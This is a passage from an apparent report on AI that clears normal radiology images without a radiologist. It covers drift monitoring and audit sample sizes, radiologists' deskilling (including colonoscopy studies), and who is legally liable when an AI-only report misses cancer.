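The ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth", because the model may misread the report. The radiologist who wrote the report may also have been wrong or have followed the AI. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject an AI's findings on chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, and the researchers took the rise as a sign of growing automation bias. A registry that measured only agreement would have recorded the rise as an improvement.

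With AI-only reading, the hospital has no radiologist's report to send to the registry for a cleared study. The registry could still count false alarms among the studies the AI flags, but not the disease that a radiologist would have found in studies the AI called normal. Those misses are the errors that matter most here, and without them, agreement between the AI and radiologists might look better than before. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals would lose their usual discrepancy audits for the same reason, so the random checks of cleared films that the group proposes would have to find these errors instead.

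### How long a random audit takes

Disagreements between an AI and a radiologist are common enough for a hospital to notice a change quickly. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, and the department investigates. The department would need only a little over 100 cases to detect a rise that large. Misses among studies the AI has cleared are much rarer, so a similar proportional rise in them would take many more cases to detect.

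Suppose an AI normally misses relevant disease in 1 of every 1,000 studies that it clears, and the rate then doubles. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of cleared studies that radiologists have to audit is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the usual miss rate and p₁ is the higher one. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With miss rates of 0.001 and 0.002, n is about 8,000. In that many studies, auditors who caught everything would expect to find 8 misses if nothing had changed and 16 if the rate had doubled.

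A site that clears 50,000 studies a year and audits 5% of them reads 2,500 a year, so it would need 3.2 years to detect a doubling in the AI's miss rate. In that time, the AI would miss disease in about 320 patients instead of 160, and the auditors would find about 16 of the 320.

The same formula shows what would shorten or lengthen the wait:

| Audit of 2,500 studies a year per site | Studies needed | Time needed |
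|---|---|---|
| One site, random sample | 8,000 | 3.2 years |
| Ten sites with the same fault, results pooled | 8,000 | Under 4 months |
| One site, only scores near the threshold | 1,600 | Under 8 months |
| One site, random sample, auditors find half of the misses | 16,000 | 6.4 years |

Pooling works well if a faulty update reaches every site at once, but badly if only one of the ten sites has a scanner problem. The pooled miss rate would then rise only from 1 to 1.1 per 1,000, and the ten sites would need about 25 years to detect it. Analysts therefore also have to look at each site and each type of scanner separately, which brings back the problem of small numbers.

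The third row assumes that half of the misses are in the tenth of cleared studies with scores closest to the threshold. That is plausible, since the AI rated those studies the least likely to be normal. But drift could also cause misses with scores far below the threshold. If a new scanner smoothed away small nodules, the affected studies might get very low scores, and an audit of only borderline studies would not include them. A sensible audit would take most of its studies from near the threshold and some at random from the rest.

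Auditors will miss some cancers themselves, which could easily double the time it takes to notice a decline. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) followed 115,973 British women for up to 39 months after a mammogram. The first human reader had flagged only 43.7% of those who turned out to have breast cancer. Many of the other cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time, so this figure understates how well auditors would do on visible tumours. But the cancers an AI has missed are likely to be harder to see than average. A study reported in AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* also found that the settings used to take a mammogram affect how well both AI and radiologists read it, so a change of settings could make the AI err more often and make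 radiologists worse at finding its errors.

Auditors would also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged 1% of the normal studies, an audit of 8,000 would produce about 80 false alarms along with the 8 or 16 real misses. Someone would have to tell the false alarms from the misses, sometimes by calling patients back for tests.

A random audit detects a large decline much faster. If the miss rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 100, about 300 audited studies would be enough to detect it, and the same site could audit that many in six weeks. The audit is slow mainly for moderate declines, which a hospital is also least likely to notice in other ways.

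The example also assumes a generous number of films. In the silent trial at five British hospital sites, the AI would have cleared 12,422 chest X-rays a year, with a significant miss in about 1 in 400. That miss rate is higher than the example's, so detecting a doubling would take only 3,200 audited films. But a 5% audit across all five sites would cover about 620 films a year, so reaching that number would take about five years.

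### Watching the images and the scores

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes checking whether the patients and images have changed from checking whether the AI has become less accurate. A hospital can do the first check on the day it takes the images. The paper notes that the second requires correct diagnoses, which are often late, expensive or unavailable.

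The simplest figure to watch is the share of studies that the AI clears. If the AI at a breast screening site clears 50,000 women a year, about 70% of those screened, the site screens nearly 1,400 women a week. A jump to 75% in a single week would be unlikely to happen by chance. Watching this figure would catch an upgrade like the one in Scotland, whether it raised or lowered the scores.

Kelly's group, mostly from Google and British hospitals, used a similar signal when they ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. They had chosen its thresholds using mammograms from around 2016. After two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers, so the researchers raised the thresholds. The AI still ranked mammograms by suspicion as well as before, but its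 thresholds had been too low, which is easier to fix than a loss of accuracy.

Even so, Kelly and colleagues found that results varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect. Screening found cancer in only 73 women in the London study. The researchers estimate that they would need 150 to 200 such cancers in each group of women to test whether the AI works equally well for that group. A decline that affected only one ethnic minority could therefore last a long time before anyone could detect it in the figures.

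More elaborate systems combine several signals. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of one such system on 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital. Every day, the system compared the previous 30 days with a reference period in late 2019 and produced a single score for changes in the images' appearance, the accompanying data and the AI's output. The test period included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which abruptly changed the hospital's patients. The score crossed the alarm level 27 days after Massachusetts declared an emergency, largely because the 30-day window still contained many earlier X-rays. At the site in the audit example, the AI would have cleared about 3,700 studies in those 27 days.

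The alarm also didn't show what had gone wrong. During the pandemic, the hospital's AI got worse at recognising enlarged hearts but better at recognising shadows in the lungs. Merkow and colleagues conclude that their score is a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in accuracy. The score stayed above the alarm level until the data ended in June 2021, so staff would have had to audit the AI, decide whether it was still safe and then set a new reference period before the alarm could signal another problem.

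The AI can also become less accurate without any visible change in the images or scores. If it stops detecting one rare kind of tumour, the share of films it clears will hardly change.

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a method from manufacturing in which staff work out how much a figure normally varies and investigate when it goes outside that range. Luis and colleagues used a version of this for individual findings. Their program used a patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the AI was to report a finding such as fluid around the lung. It kept a running total of how far the AI's results departed from these estimates, and raised an alarm if the odds of a positive result seemed to have doubled or halved. It found few such changes. But neither AI was updated during the study and the researchers did not introduce a fault, so the study did little to test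 whether the program would catch one. They also could not analyse this part of the data from one of the two trusts, because the system deleted its raw data after 30 days. A hospital would need to keep such records for much longer to investigate a cancer missed two years earlier.

### A second AI and test images

A second AI could check each study that the first one clears and send it to a radiologist if the two disagree. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a group of models that do this for software that detects brain bleeds, so that physicians know how far to trust each result.

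A second AI could help radiologists find more misses without reading more studies. Suppose it questions 5% of the 50,000 cleared studies and these include half of the 50 misses. Radiologists would read 2,500 studies, as in the random audit, but find 25 misses a year instead of two or three. That is much better for patients, but it is a less reliable measure of drift. Two AIs trained on similar images may both fail when a scanner changes, so misses might increase while the number of disagreements stays the same. A hospital would still need some random checks to find what both AIs were missing.

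A hospital can also keep a few hundred old studies with confirmed diagnoses and run the AI on them after every update. It will find out within hours whether the new version gives different results. The comparison of the two lung nodule programs worked similarly. But old images can't reveal a problem with a new scanner. For that, the hospital needs new images from patients whose diagnoses are certain, and these take time to collect. In Scotland, there were so few cancer cases from after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 extra ones before the manufacturer could set a reliable threshold.

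### Later diagnoses

Many missed diseases are eventually diagnosed. A screening programme can link its records to a cancer registry and count the women who were diagnosed after the AI cleared them. This covers every cleared woman instead of one in twenty, and it includes cancers that an auditor would have missed. The Royal College regards tissue results and patients' eventual outcomes as the ideal standard for checking an AI.

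One drawback is delay, since a cancer missed in England in 2027 might not come to light until the woman's next mammogram in 2030, by which time the hospital may be using different software. Local records may also be incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found that some screening services' databases lacked cancers diagnosed between screenings, and had to add known cases to match the national figures. Some of the cancers in the count will also have been invisible on the mammogram, so a programme has to compare the rate with earlier years or have experts look at the old images.

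A cancer registry could show how many patients were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year of a chest X-ray that the AI had cleared. It would not include missed cases of pneumonia or collapsed lung. Hospitals would have to look for those in later admissions and repeat X-rays, and they would not find patients who went to a different hospital or recovered without coming back.

### What Vara's system tracks

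Vara gives a monitoring system called ATMON much of the credit for its certificate for clearing mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, ATMON sets and monitors each site's operating point. It also tracks changes in mammography hardware, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, the recall rate and the cancer detection rate. When these move outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. MedTech Dive reports that the system helped Vara meet the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

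Some of these signals would arrive quickly. ATMON could detect a new machine or a failed connection at once, and a shift in the operating point within days. It would probably have caught the upgrade in Scotland if it had been running there.

The cancer detection rate is slower to show a decline, but it is still useful because radiologists can't find cancers on mammograms that the AI has cleared. Suppose again that a site clears 50,000 women a year, or 70% of those screened, and that 9 women per 1,000 screened have a cancer that screening could find. Radiologists would find at most about 590 cancers a year if the AI missed 50, and at most about 540 if it missed 100. The same statistical test as before would take about 17 months to detect that drop, roughly half the time needed for the 5% audit, and nobody would have to read extra mammograms.

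This works only if the underlying cancer rate stays the same. Vara notes that European programmes are extending the ages at which they invite women, which will change the rate. The estimate also depends on the AI missing as many as 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared women. The Norwegian study suggests a rate of about 3.5 per 10,000, at which both the audit and the detection rate would take nine years or more to reveal a doubling in missed cancers. A doubling takes longer to notice when the AI misses fewer cancers to begin with, though fewer women are harmed in the meantime.

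Vara says it has tracked every clinical case since 2019, but radiologists were reading the mammograms throughout, so the company could compare their findings with the AI's. Its announcement does not give the limits at which ATMON stops AI-only reading or any results on how quickly it detects a fault. Vara also offers ATMON to customers whose radiologists read every mammogram, and their sites would be a good place to test it. An outside group could take sites where a machine had been upgraded and check whether ATMON raised an alarm, how long it took, and how many cancers the AI would have cleared by then.

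Independent evidence is scarce for other systems too. Merkow's group tested a system it had built, and some of the researchers who tested FAMOS work for Newton's Tree, the company that developed it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has deployed 17 of its own imaging algorithms, and notes that few hospitals have published their practical experience. None of these studies tested monitoring in a service where AI was already reading images alone.

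A programme that had cut its radiologists after the AI took over most of the normal mammograms could not quickly return a site to full radiologist reading. It would have to delay results or borrow readers. It would also want someone to reread the mammograms that the AI had cleared since the fault began.

### Guidance for hospitals and a national system

In its guidance of March 2026, the Royal College asks departments to start by listing their AI products, with the version and installation date of each. British regulations have required such a list since October 2024 for software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. Without one, a department would struggle to connect a sudden change with an update.

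Departments should then monitor whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. A named person should be responsible for this monitoring. The College recommends particular vigilance after any change to the AI, the scanners or the image-processing software. It also suggests watching quick indicators between full audits, such as the share of studies that the AI flags. If accuracy falls, the department might add checks or suspend the AI while it investigates.

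Much of this would suit AI-only reading, but the College wrote it for departments where people still report the studies. Its main warning sign, a rise in disagreement between the AI and humans, isn't available for cleared studies because no human reads them. It also lets each department choose how many studies to audit and what result should trigger action. That is reasonable for common errors, but most departments could not afford to audit enough studies to learn much about misses as rare as 1 in 1,000.

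The Royal College of Radiologists' separate position paper of January 2026 offers a better answer, although the College proposed it mainly to reduce the burden on clinicians. The paper calls for a single national system to monitor AI in the health service. The system would give clinicians a simple way to report errors, collect performance data from hospitals where relevant, and quickly alert departments to problems found locally or elsewhere. The College also wants to address the concern that companies are "marking their own homework". It accepts that the system would be difficult to build and would need pilots at a variety of sites.

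The United States has less law to build on. Continuous monitoring in radiology practices is not compulsory there, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*. But the American College of Radiology (2026) advises practices, in its new practice parameter, to watch for drift and define "stop rules". The Assess-AI registry already pools results from many hospitals. To be useful for AI-only reading, it would need radiologists' reports on a random sample of the studies the AI has cleared.

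A national system could also control how updates spread. If a manufacturer released each new version to a tenth of hospitals first, analysts could compare those hospitals with the rest, which would still be running the old version. Staggered upgrades in Scotland made the cause of the problem clear in much the same way. A faulty version would also reach far fewer patients.

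## What happens to radiologists' skills, training and remaining work

AI-only reading could leave hospitals with fewer people who can read routine images. Hospitals would still need such people to audit cleared studies and to return to full reading if a fault required it. Radiologists may lose the skill (deskilling), trainees may never acquire it (never-skilling), or trainees may learn from the AI's errors and repeat them (mis-skilling). Beger and colleagues take these distinctions from research on clinical trainees who use AI. A consultant who has read tens of thousands of chest X-rays may need only some practice to recover a lost skill, but a trainee who has read few would still have to learn it.

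### Why normal films matter

A normal chest X-ray can be hard to recognise as normal. A nipple, or the place where a rib crosses a blood vessel, can look like a nodule. A radiologist who has seen thousands of healthy chests knows how much such shadows vary and sets her threshold for calling a film abnormal accordingly. She will send healthy people for CT scans if that threshold drifts down and miss tumours if it drifts up. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal films will lose this calibration. They add that some people consider it harder to recognise a normal film confidently than to spot disease. Residents (trainee radiologists) often need repeated exposure to mammograms before their thresholds become reliable, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*.

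AI-only reading would still leave radiologists with many normal films, because the AI also flags many healthy people. The plainest normal films would disappear from their work, so trainees would learn what "normal" means mainly from films unusual enough for the AI to flag. Those films are good practice for difficult decisions but a poor way to learn what an ordinary chest looks like.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

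The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen and that switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

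The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The patients may have changed in other ways, though. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave the centres room for more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even on days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. A change in the patients would explain the lower rate, although doctors who had become less attentive might also find fewer adenomas on AI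 days.

The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important. The drop was biggest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which could partly be chance. The doctors still found about 6 advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies.

Someone with 28 years' experience probably wouldn't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such software become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which might pass once the AI was gone.

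A Norwegian trial points the same way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

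| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement from before to after disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Neither group got detectably worse. Among the experienced doctors, the results make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely. But these doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

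Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura's group in which unaided detection did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring, but doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) compared just six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez reviewed the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is.

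All these doctors still examined every patient themselves, but with AI-only reading, radiologists would stop looking at some images. The closest parallel may be a group of accountants described in Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*. They had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Evidence from radiology

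There is little direct evidence from radiology, and most of it concerns trainees who use AI as an assistant. In a French study summarised in *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, AI raised eight residents' sensitivity on chest X-rays from 43% to 53% and their specificity from 90% to 94%. Without the AI, their performance then returned to its starting level, with no lasting gain or loss of skill.

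In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents in Brescia scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from Covid-19 patients. When AI help was optional, they asked for it in 70% of cases. They scored more accurately with AI and resisted its larger errors, which is mild evidence against mis-skilling. The study did not test whether relying on AI weakened their own reading over time. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

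Trainees can also learn from AI if they use it for study. In a trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

Radiologists mostly talk about deskilling as a future problem. Those who took part in *From resistance to reliance* feared that residents with constant AI support would not develop diagnostic intuition, but few described having already lost skill themselves.

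### How the share of abnormal cases affects readers

Researchers know more about how people's reading changes when disease becomes rarer or more common among the images they see. When disease is rare, people miss a larger share of it and raise fewer false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next* attributes this largely to a higher threshold for reporting disease, and notes that people also stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything.

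*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested this in breast screening by adding extra mammograms to the ordinary work of a practice with 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing. Six of the radiologists also read mammograms in a laboratory test where cancer was much more common. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in ordinary practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* similarly found that radiologists who read a set of mammograms with many cancers had much higher sensitivity, and much lower specificity, than those who had originally read the same mammograms at screening.

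When AI clears normal studies, disease becomes more common among those radiologists still read. These findings predict that radiologists would miss fewer of the cancers on flagged mammograms and recall more healthy women, roughly the opposite of what people fear from deskilling. The change may be small, since in the earlier screening example the share of women with cancer rises only from 1% overall to about 3% among those flagged at the bolder setting. The extra mammograms in the 14-radiologist practice raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, which the researchers thought too small an increase to affect the readers. For chest X-rays, *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* describes eye-tracking studies in which readers who expected more disease looked for longer but were no more accurate.

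The effect matters more for whoever audits the cleared films. If 1 in 400 contains a significant miss, as in the British silent trial, an auditor could work for days without finding one, and people search least thoroughly when what they are looking for is rare.

### Harder cases and fewer easy ones

Nash and colleagues expect radiologists to be left with a disproportionate number of complex or subtle films, which would make them more tired and lead to more mistakes. This is plausible, but they present no measurements. Easy films might give radiologists a rest between hard ones, or they might add to their fatigue.

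The effect would vary from job to job. British consultants spend most of their reading time on CT and MRI, so losing half of the chest X-rays would hardly change their day. A breast screening reader might lose 70% of her mammograms, and the rest would probably take longer to read. In the study of reader bias, radiologists averaged 21 seconds per examination without AI. If that average came from 15 seconds for each of the 70% that an AI clears and 35 seconds for each of the others, clearing them would save only half of the reading time. If the programme filled that time with more flagged mammograms, the reader would see twice as many doubtful images in each session. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, which would use up some of the time saved.

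### Ways to keep the skill

Mori, who co-wrote both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Several proposed remedies have practical problems.

One option is to mix some cleared studies back into the worklist. In the screening example, the AI cleared 6,935 women and flagged 3,065. Adding a random 5% of the cleared mammograms would give radiologists about 347 more to read, an increase of 11%. They would see some ordinary mammograms again, and the same readings could count towards an audit. But the share of women in the worklist with cancer would fall only from 3.1% to 2.8%. To bring it back to 1%, the programme would have to return nearly all the mammograms the AI had cleared, and radiologists would probably start missing more cancers again.

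Nash and colleagues propose teaching trainees with lists of selected normal films. A trainee who knows that every film on a list is normal has no decision to make, so the lists should also include some unlabelled abnormal films.

They also suggest that trainees give a second report on films the AI has classified as normal. This would give trainees practice and could save consultants' time, but it is a poor way to run an audit. With a miss rate of 1 in 400, 2,500 films would contain about six significant misses, many of them too subtle for a beginner to spot. Trainees would also get little feedback. If a trainee and the AI both miss a tumour, nobody corrects the trainee, and if teachers mark trainees against the AI's answers, they will learn to miss what it misses. Trainees would learn more from old films with confirmed diagnoses, and a consultant would still have to do the audit.

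Practice on cases with known answers has some experimental support. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most laboratory attempts to stop people missing rare targets, mainly in X-rays of baggage, failed. A burst of practice with many targets and full feedback, just before people searched for rare ones, seemed to help. An auditor could warm up this way before each session, although the researchers had not tried it with radiologists.

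Hiding known cancers among the real cases is less promising. In a simulated breast screening experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants found more targets when researchers added fake ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to 20%. Planted cases would still be useful for checking whether an auditor is competent.

For images that both AI and radiologists read, Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends that trainees interpret the image before they see the AI's assessment, then compare it with their own. Wu also recommends that they study cases in which the AI was wrong. These methods are sensible and easy to adopt, but trainees can use them only with images that are still sent to radiologists.

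### Could radiologists let the skill go?

Medicine has dropped skills before. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. Wu similarly sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive tasks that AI does reliably, but adds that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise the AI's errors.

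If AI reads normal chest X-rays better than radiologists do, it may not be worth keeping every radiologist able to clear them quickly. Audits need only a few good readers. At the three to four minutes per film reported from Leiden, auditing 5% of 50,000 cleared films would take about 125 to 165 hours a year.

Outages are a bigger problem, because a hospital that has to withdraw its AI needs many readers at once. A breast screening programme can postpone its reading for a day or two, but if a fault takes months to fix, it will depend on people who may not have read an ordinary screening list for years. The Norwegian trial is somewhat reassuring about doctors who had used AI as an assistant, but the accountants' situation is closer to this one. Regular sessions of full reading would keep more people in practice, but would use up some of the time the AI saves.

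The best reason to keep the skill is that radiologists would need it every day for the difficult cases. To decide whether a faint shadow on a flagged film is a tumour, a radiologist has to know what harmless shadows look like. Surgeons could stop opening the abdomen because their newer tools came to handle the complications too, but an AI that passes its doubtful films to a radiologist can't yet handle the difficult cases alone.

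### Three forecasts for 2035

Beger, Korchi and Agten each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035 without consulting the others. They agree that AI will handle much more of the routine reading and that radiologists will remain accountable for its work, but disagree about how many radiologists there will be and how good their jobs will be:

| | Number of radiologists | The job |
|---|---|---|
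| Korchi | Grows with demand for imaging | Broader, with more complex cases and more contact with patients |
| Beger | Falls as each radiologist does more | Harder but better, for those who still have it |
| Agten | Falls | Splits into three tiers |

In Agten's forecast, a small, highly paid group handles the hardest cases and governs the AI. A second group does hands-on work, such as ultrasound and guiding needles. A large remote workforce checks AI output at high volume, for little more than a resident's pay.

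These are opinions from people with different financial interests. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging AI, and Korchi, the most optimistic of the three, has shares in or advises many companies in the field. Agten declares no conflicts of interest. The paper acknowledges that Agten's version has the least direct evidence, since no health system yet uses autonomous reporting on that scale.

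Agten's low-paid tier would exist because someone still has to sign off the AI's work, and that person need not be highly paid. A law requiring a physician to validate every study, like the one the American College of Radiology proposes, could therefore help create that tier. A hospital that audited only a sample of the studies its AI cleared would need far fewer checkers.

Work in the tier would also be poor training. Beger and colleagues point out that reviewing an AI's output is different from reading an image from scratch, so years of checking might not prepare anyone to join the small group that handles the hardest cases.

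## Who answers for an AI-only report

Suppose a 62-year-old lifelong smoker sees his doctor about a cough and weight loss. She orders a chest X-ray, the hospital's AI reports it as normal, and no radiologist looks at it. Ten months later he coughs up blood, and a CT scan shows lung cancer. A radiologist then looks at the old X-ray and sees a shadow at the root of the left lung.

If a radiologist had reported that film, the man could bring an ordinary malpractice claim over her reading. He can't sue the AI, because it has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to *AI in healthcare*, an update from the law firm Browne Jacobson. The same is true under American law.

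In the United States and Germany, a patient who claims malpractice has to prove that someone owed him a duty of care, breached it and injured him as a result (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). English law is similar. A tumour visible on an earlier image doesn't prove a breach, because competent radiologists miss things too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to convince jurors of this once someone has shown them the tumour.

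Whomever he sues, the man also has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. English courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. If the delay cut his chance of survival from 40% to 25%, he may get nothing in England for the lost chance, although many American states would compensate him.

### The manufacturer

In a product liability claim, the man would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed him. In principle, he would not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless, whereas a malpractice claim depends on how someone behaved. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* also distinguishes a radiologist's fault from a defect in medical equipment.

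This may not be easier than a malpractice claim, because one miss doesn't make a product defective. If the manufacturer says its AI is 99% sensitive, it should be expected to miss 1 abnormal film in 100, and his may have been one of those. He would have a better case if the AI performed worse than the company stated, or if the company knew of a weakness and didn't disclose it. One such weakness might be that the AI wasn't built to look for masses at the root of the lung, which may explain the serious miss in the Dutch chest X-ray study. A clear warning about this might protect the manufacturer, but the hospital would then have to explain why it let the AI clear chest X-rays.

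Most of the evidence a claimant needs is in the software company's records. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, should help. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date.

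Manufacturers of radiology AI usually state in their instructions that the healthcare professional using it is responsible for all decisions based on its output. Nash and colleagues find it difficult to see how this could apply to autonomous AI. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. That reluctance makes sense when a doctor makes the final decision, but no doctor decided that this man's film was normal.

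### The hospital

To sue the hospital successfully, the man would have to show that it chose, tested, configured or monitored the AI carelessly. His claim would be strong if the hospital had used the AI on patients its certification didn't cover, or had ignored a sudden rise in the share of films the AI cleared.

A failure to audit would look bad in court, but the patient would struggle to show that it harmed him. If the hospital should have reread a random 5% of cleared films, his had only a 1 in 20 chance of being included. He could argue instead that audits would have exposed a wider fault before his X-ray, but audits can take years to detect even a doubling of a low miss rate. A hospital could therefore neglect its audits for a long time before any one patient could prove that the neglect injured him.

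### The radiologist who set up the service

The radiologist who introduced the AI never saw the man's film, so a court would first have to decide whether she owed him a duty. If she did, his claim would be about her choices, such as the AI's operating point. He would need experts to testify that no competent radiologist would have chosen that setting.

They might say so if she had let the AI clear films at a setting meant for detecting disease, because that setting missed many more urgent findings in the Dutch study than a cautious one did. But he would probably lose if she chose a cautious setting on good evidence, even though she knew then that the AI would miss disease in some patients.

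### The doctor who ordered the X-ray

His own doctor may be the easiest of the four to sue. She met him, knew that he smoked and was losing weight, and should have known that a normal X-ray doesn't rule out cancer. Nash and colleagues use a nearly identical patient as an example of someone who may still need a CT scan.

The referring doctor could argue that she relied on the hospital's report. This defence is weaker if the report was labelled as produced by AI and told her she could ask for a radiologist's reading. The label gives her useful information but also shifts some of the responsibility to her. Breast screening usually involves no referring doctor, so a woman whose cancer was missed would have one fewer party to sue.

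### If everyone acted reasonably

The man could lose against all four, because a good AI that a hospital uses carefully will still miss some tumours. Patients already go uncompensated when a radiologist makes a reasonable mistake. But in those cases a court can ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the shadow, a test of carelessness that it can't apply to software.

Lawmakers could let courts judge an AI's report by the standard they apply to a radiologist's. If the AI missed a tumour that a competent radiologist would have reported, the patient would receive compensation whether or not the software was defective. Replacing the radiologist would therefore not leave the patient worse off legally. Lawmakers would still have to decide who pays the compensation.

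The Royal College of Radiologists lists three ways that others have proposed to assign liability. The manufacturer could share it with the hospital trust, share it with the government, or bear it alone when the AI works autonomously. Some of the College's members think a clinician should always bear some responsibility, but the College says it is unclear what this would mean in practice.

The case for making the manufacturer solely liable is that it knows the software best, earns money from it and can spread the cost of errors over many hospitals. But the hospital controls the scanners and decides which patients to include. If a scanner upgrade like the one in Scotland made an unchanged AI miss more cancers, the manufacturer would have to pay for a change it might not have known about. A company that accepts sole liability will want prompt notice of new equipment and control over each site's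 settings.

Shared liability can work in two ways. Suppose a court awards the man €100,000 and puts 70% of the fault on the manufacturer and 30% on the hospital. If each pays only its own share and the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, he gets €30,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full €100,000 from the hospital, which must then try to recover the manufacturer's share. Joint and several liability suits patients better, since many AI companies are young and may not survive until a missed cancer comes to court. In Britain, whether the trust or the government shares liability with the manufacturer matters less than it seems, because taxpayers fund both.

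An experiment with American mock jurors gives another reason to prefer joint and several liability. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 people to divide the fault in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping or data loss. At first, 36% put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

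None of the cases involved medical images, but jurors might similarly blame the man with lung cancer for waiting ten months to go back to his doctor. A few American states still follow the rule of contributory negligence, under which he would get nothing if jurors found him even slightly at fault.

### Manufacturers that accept liability

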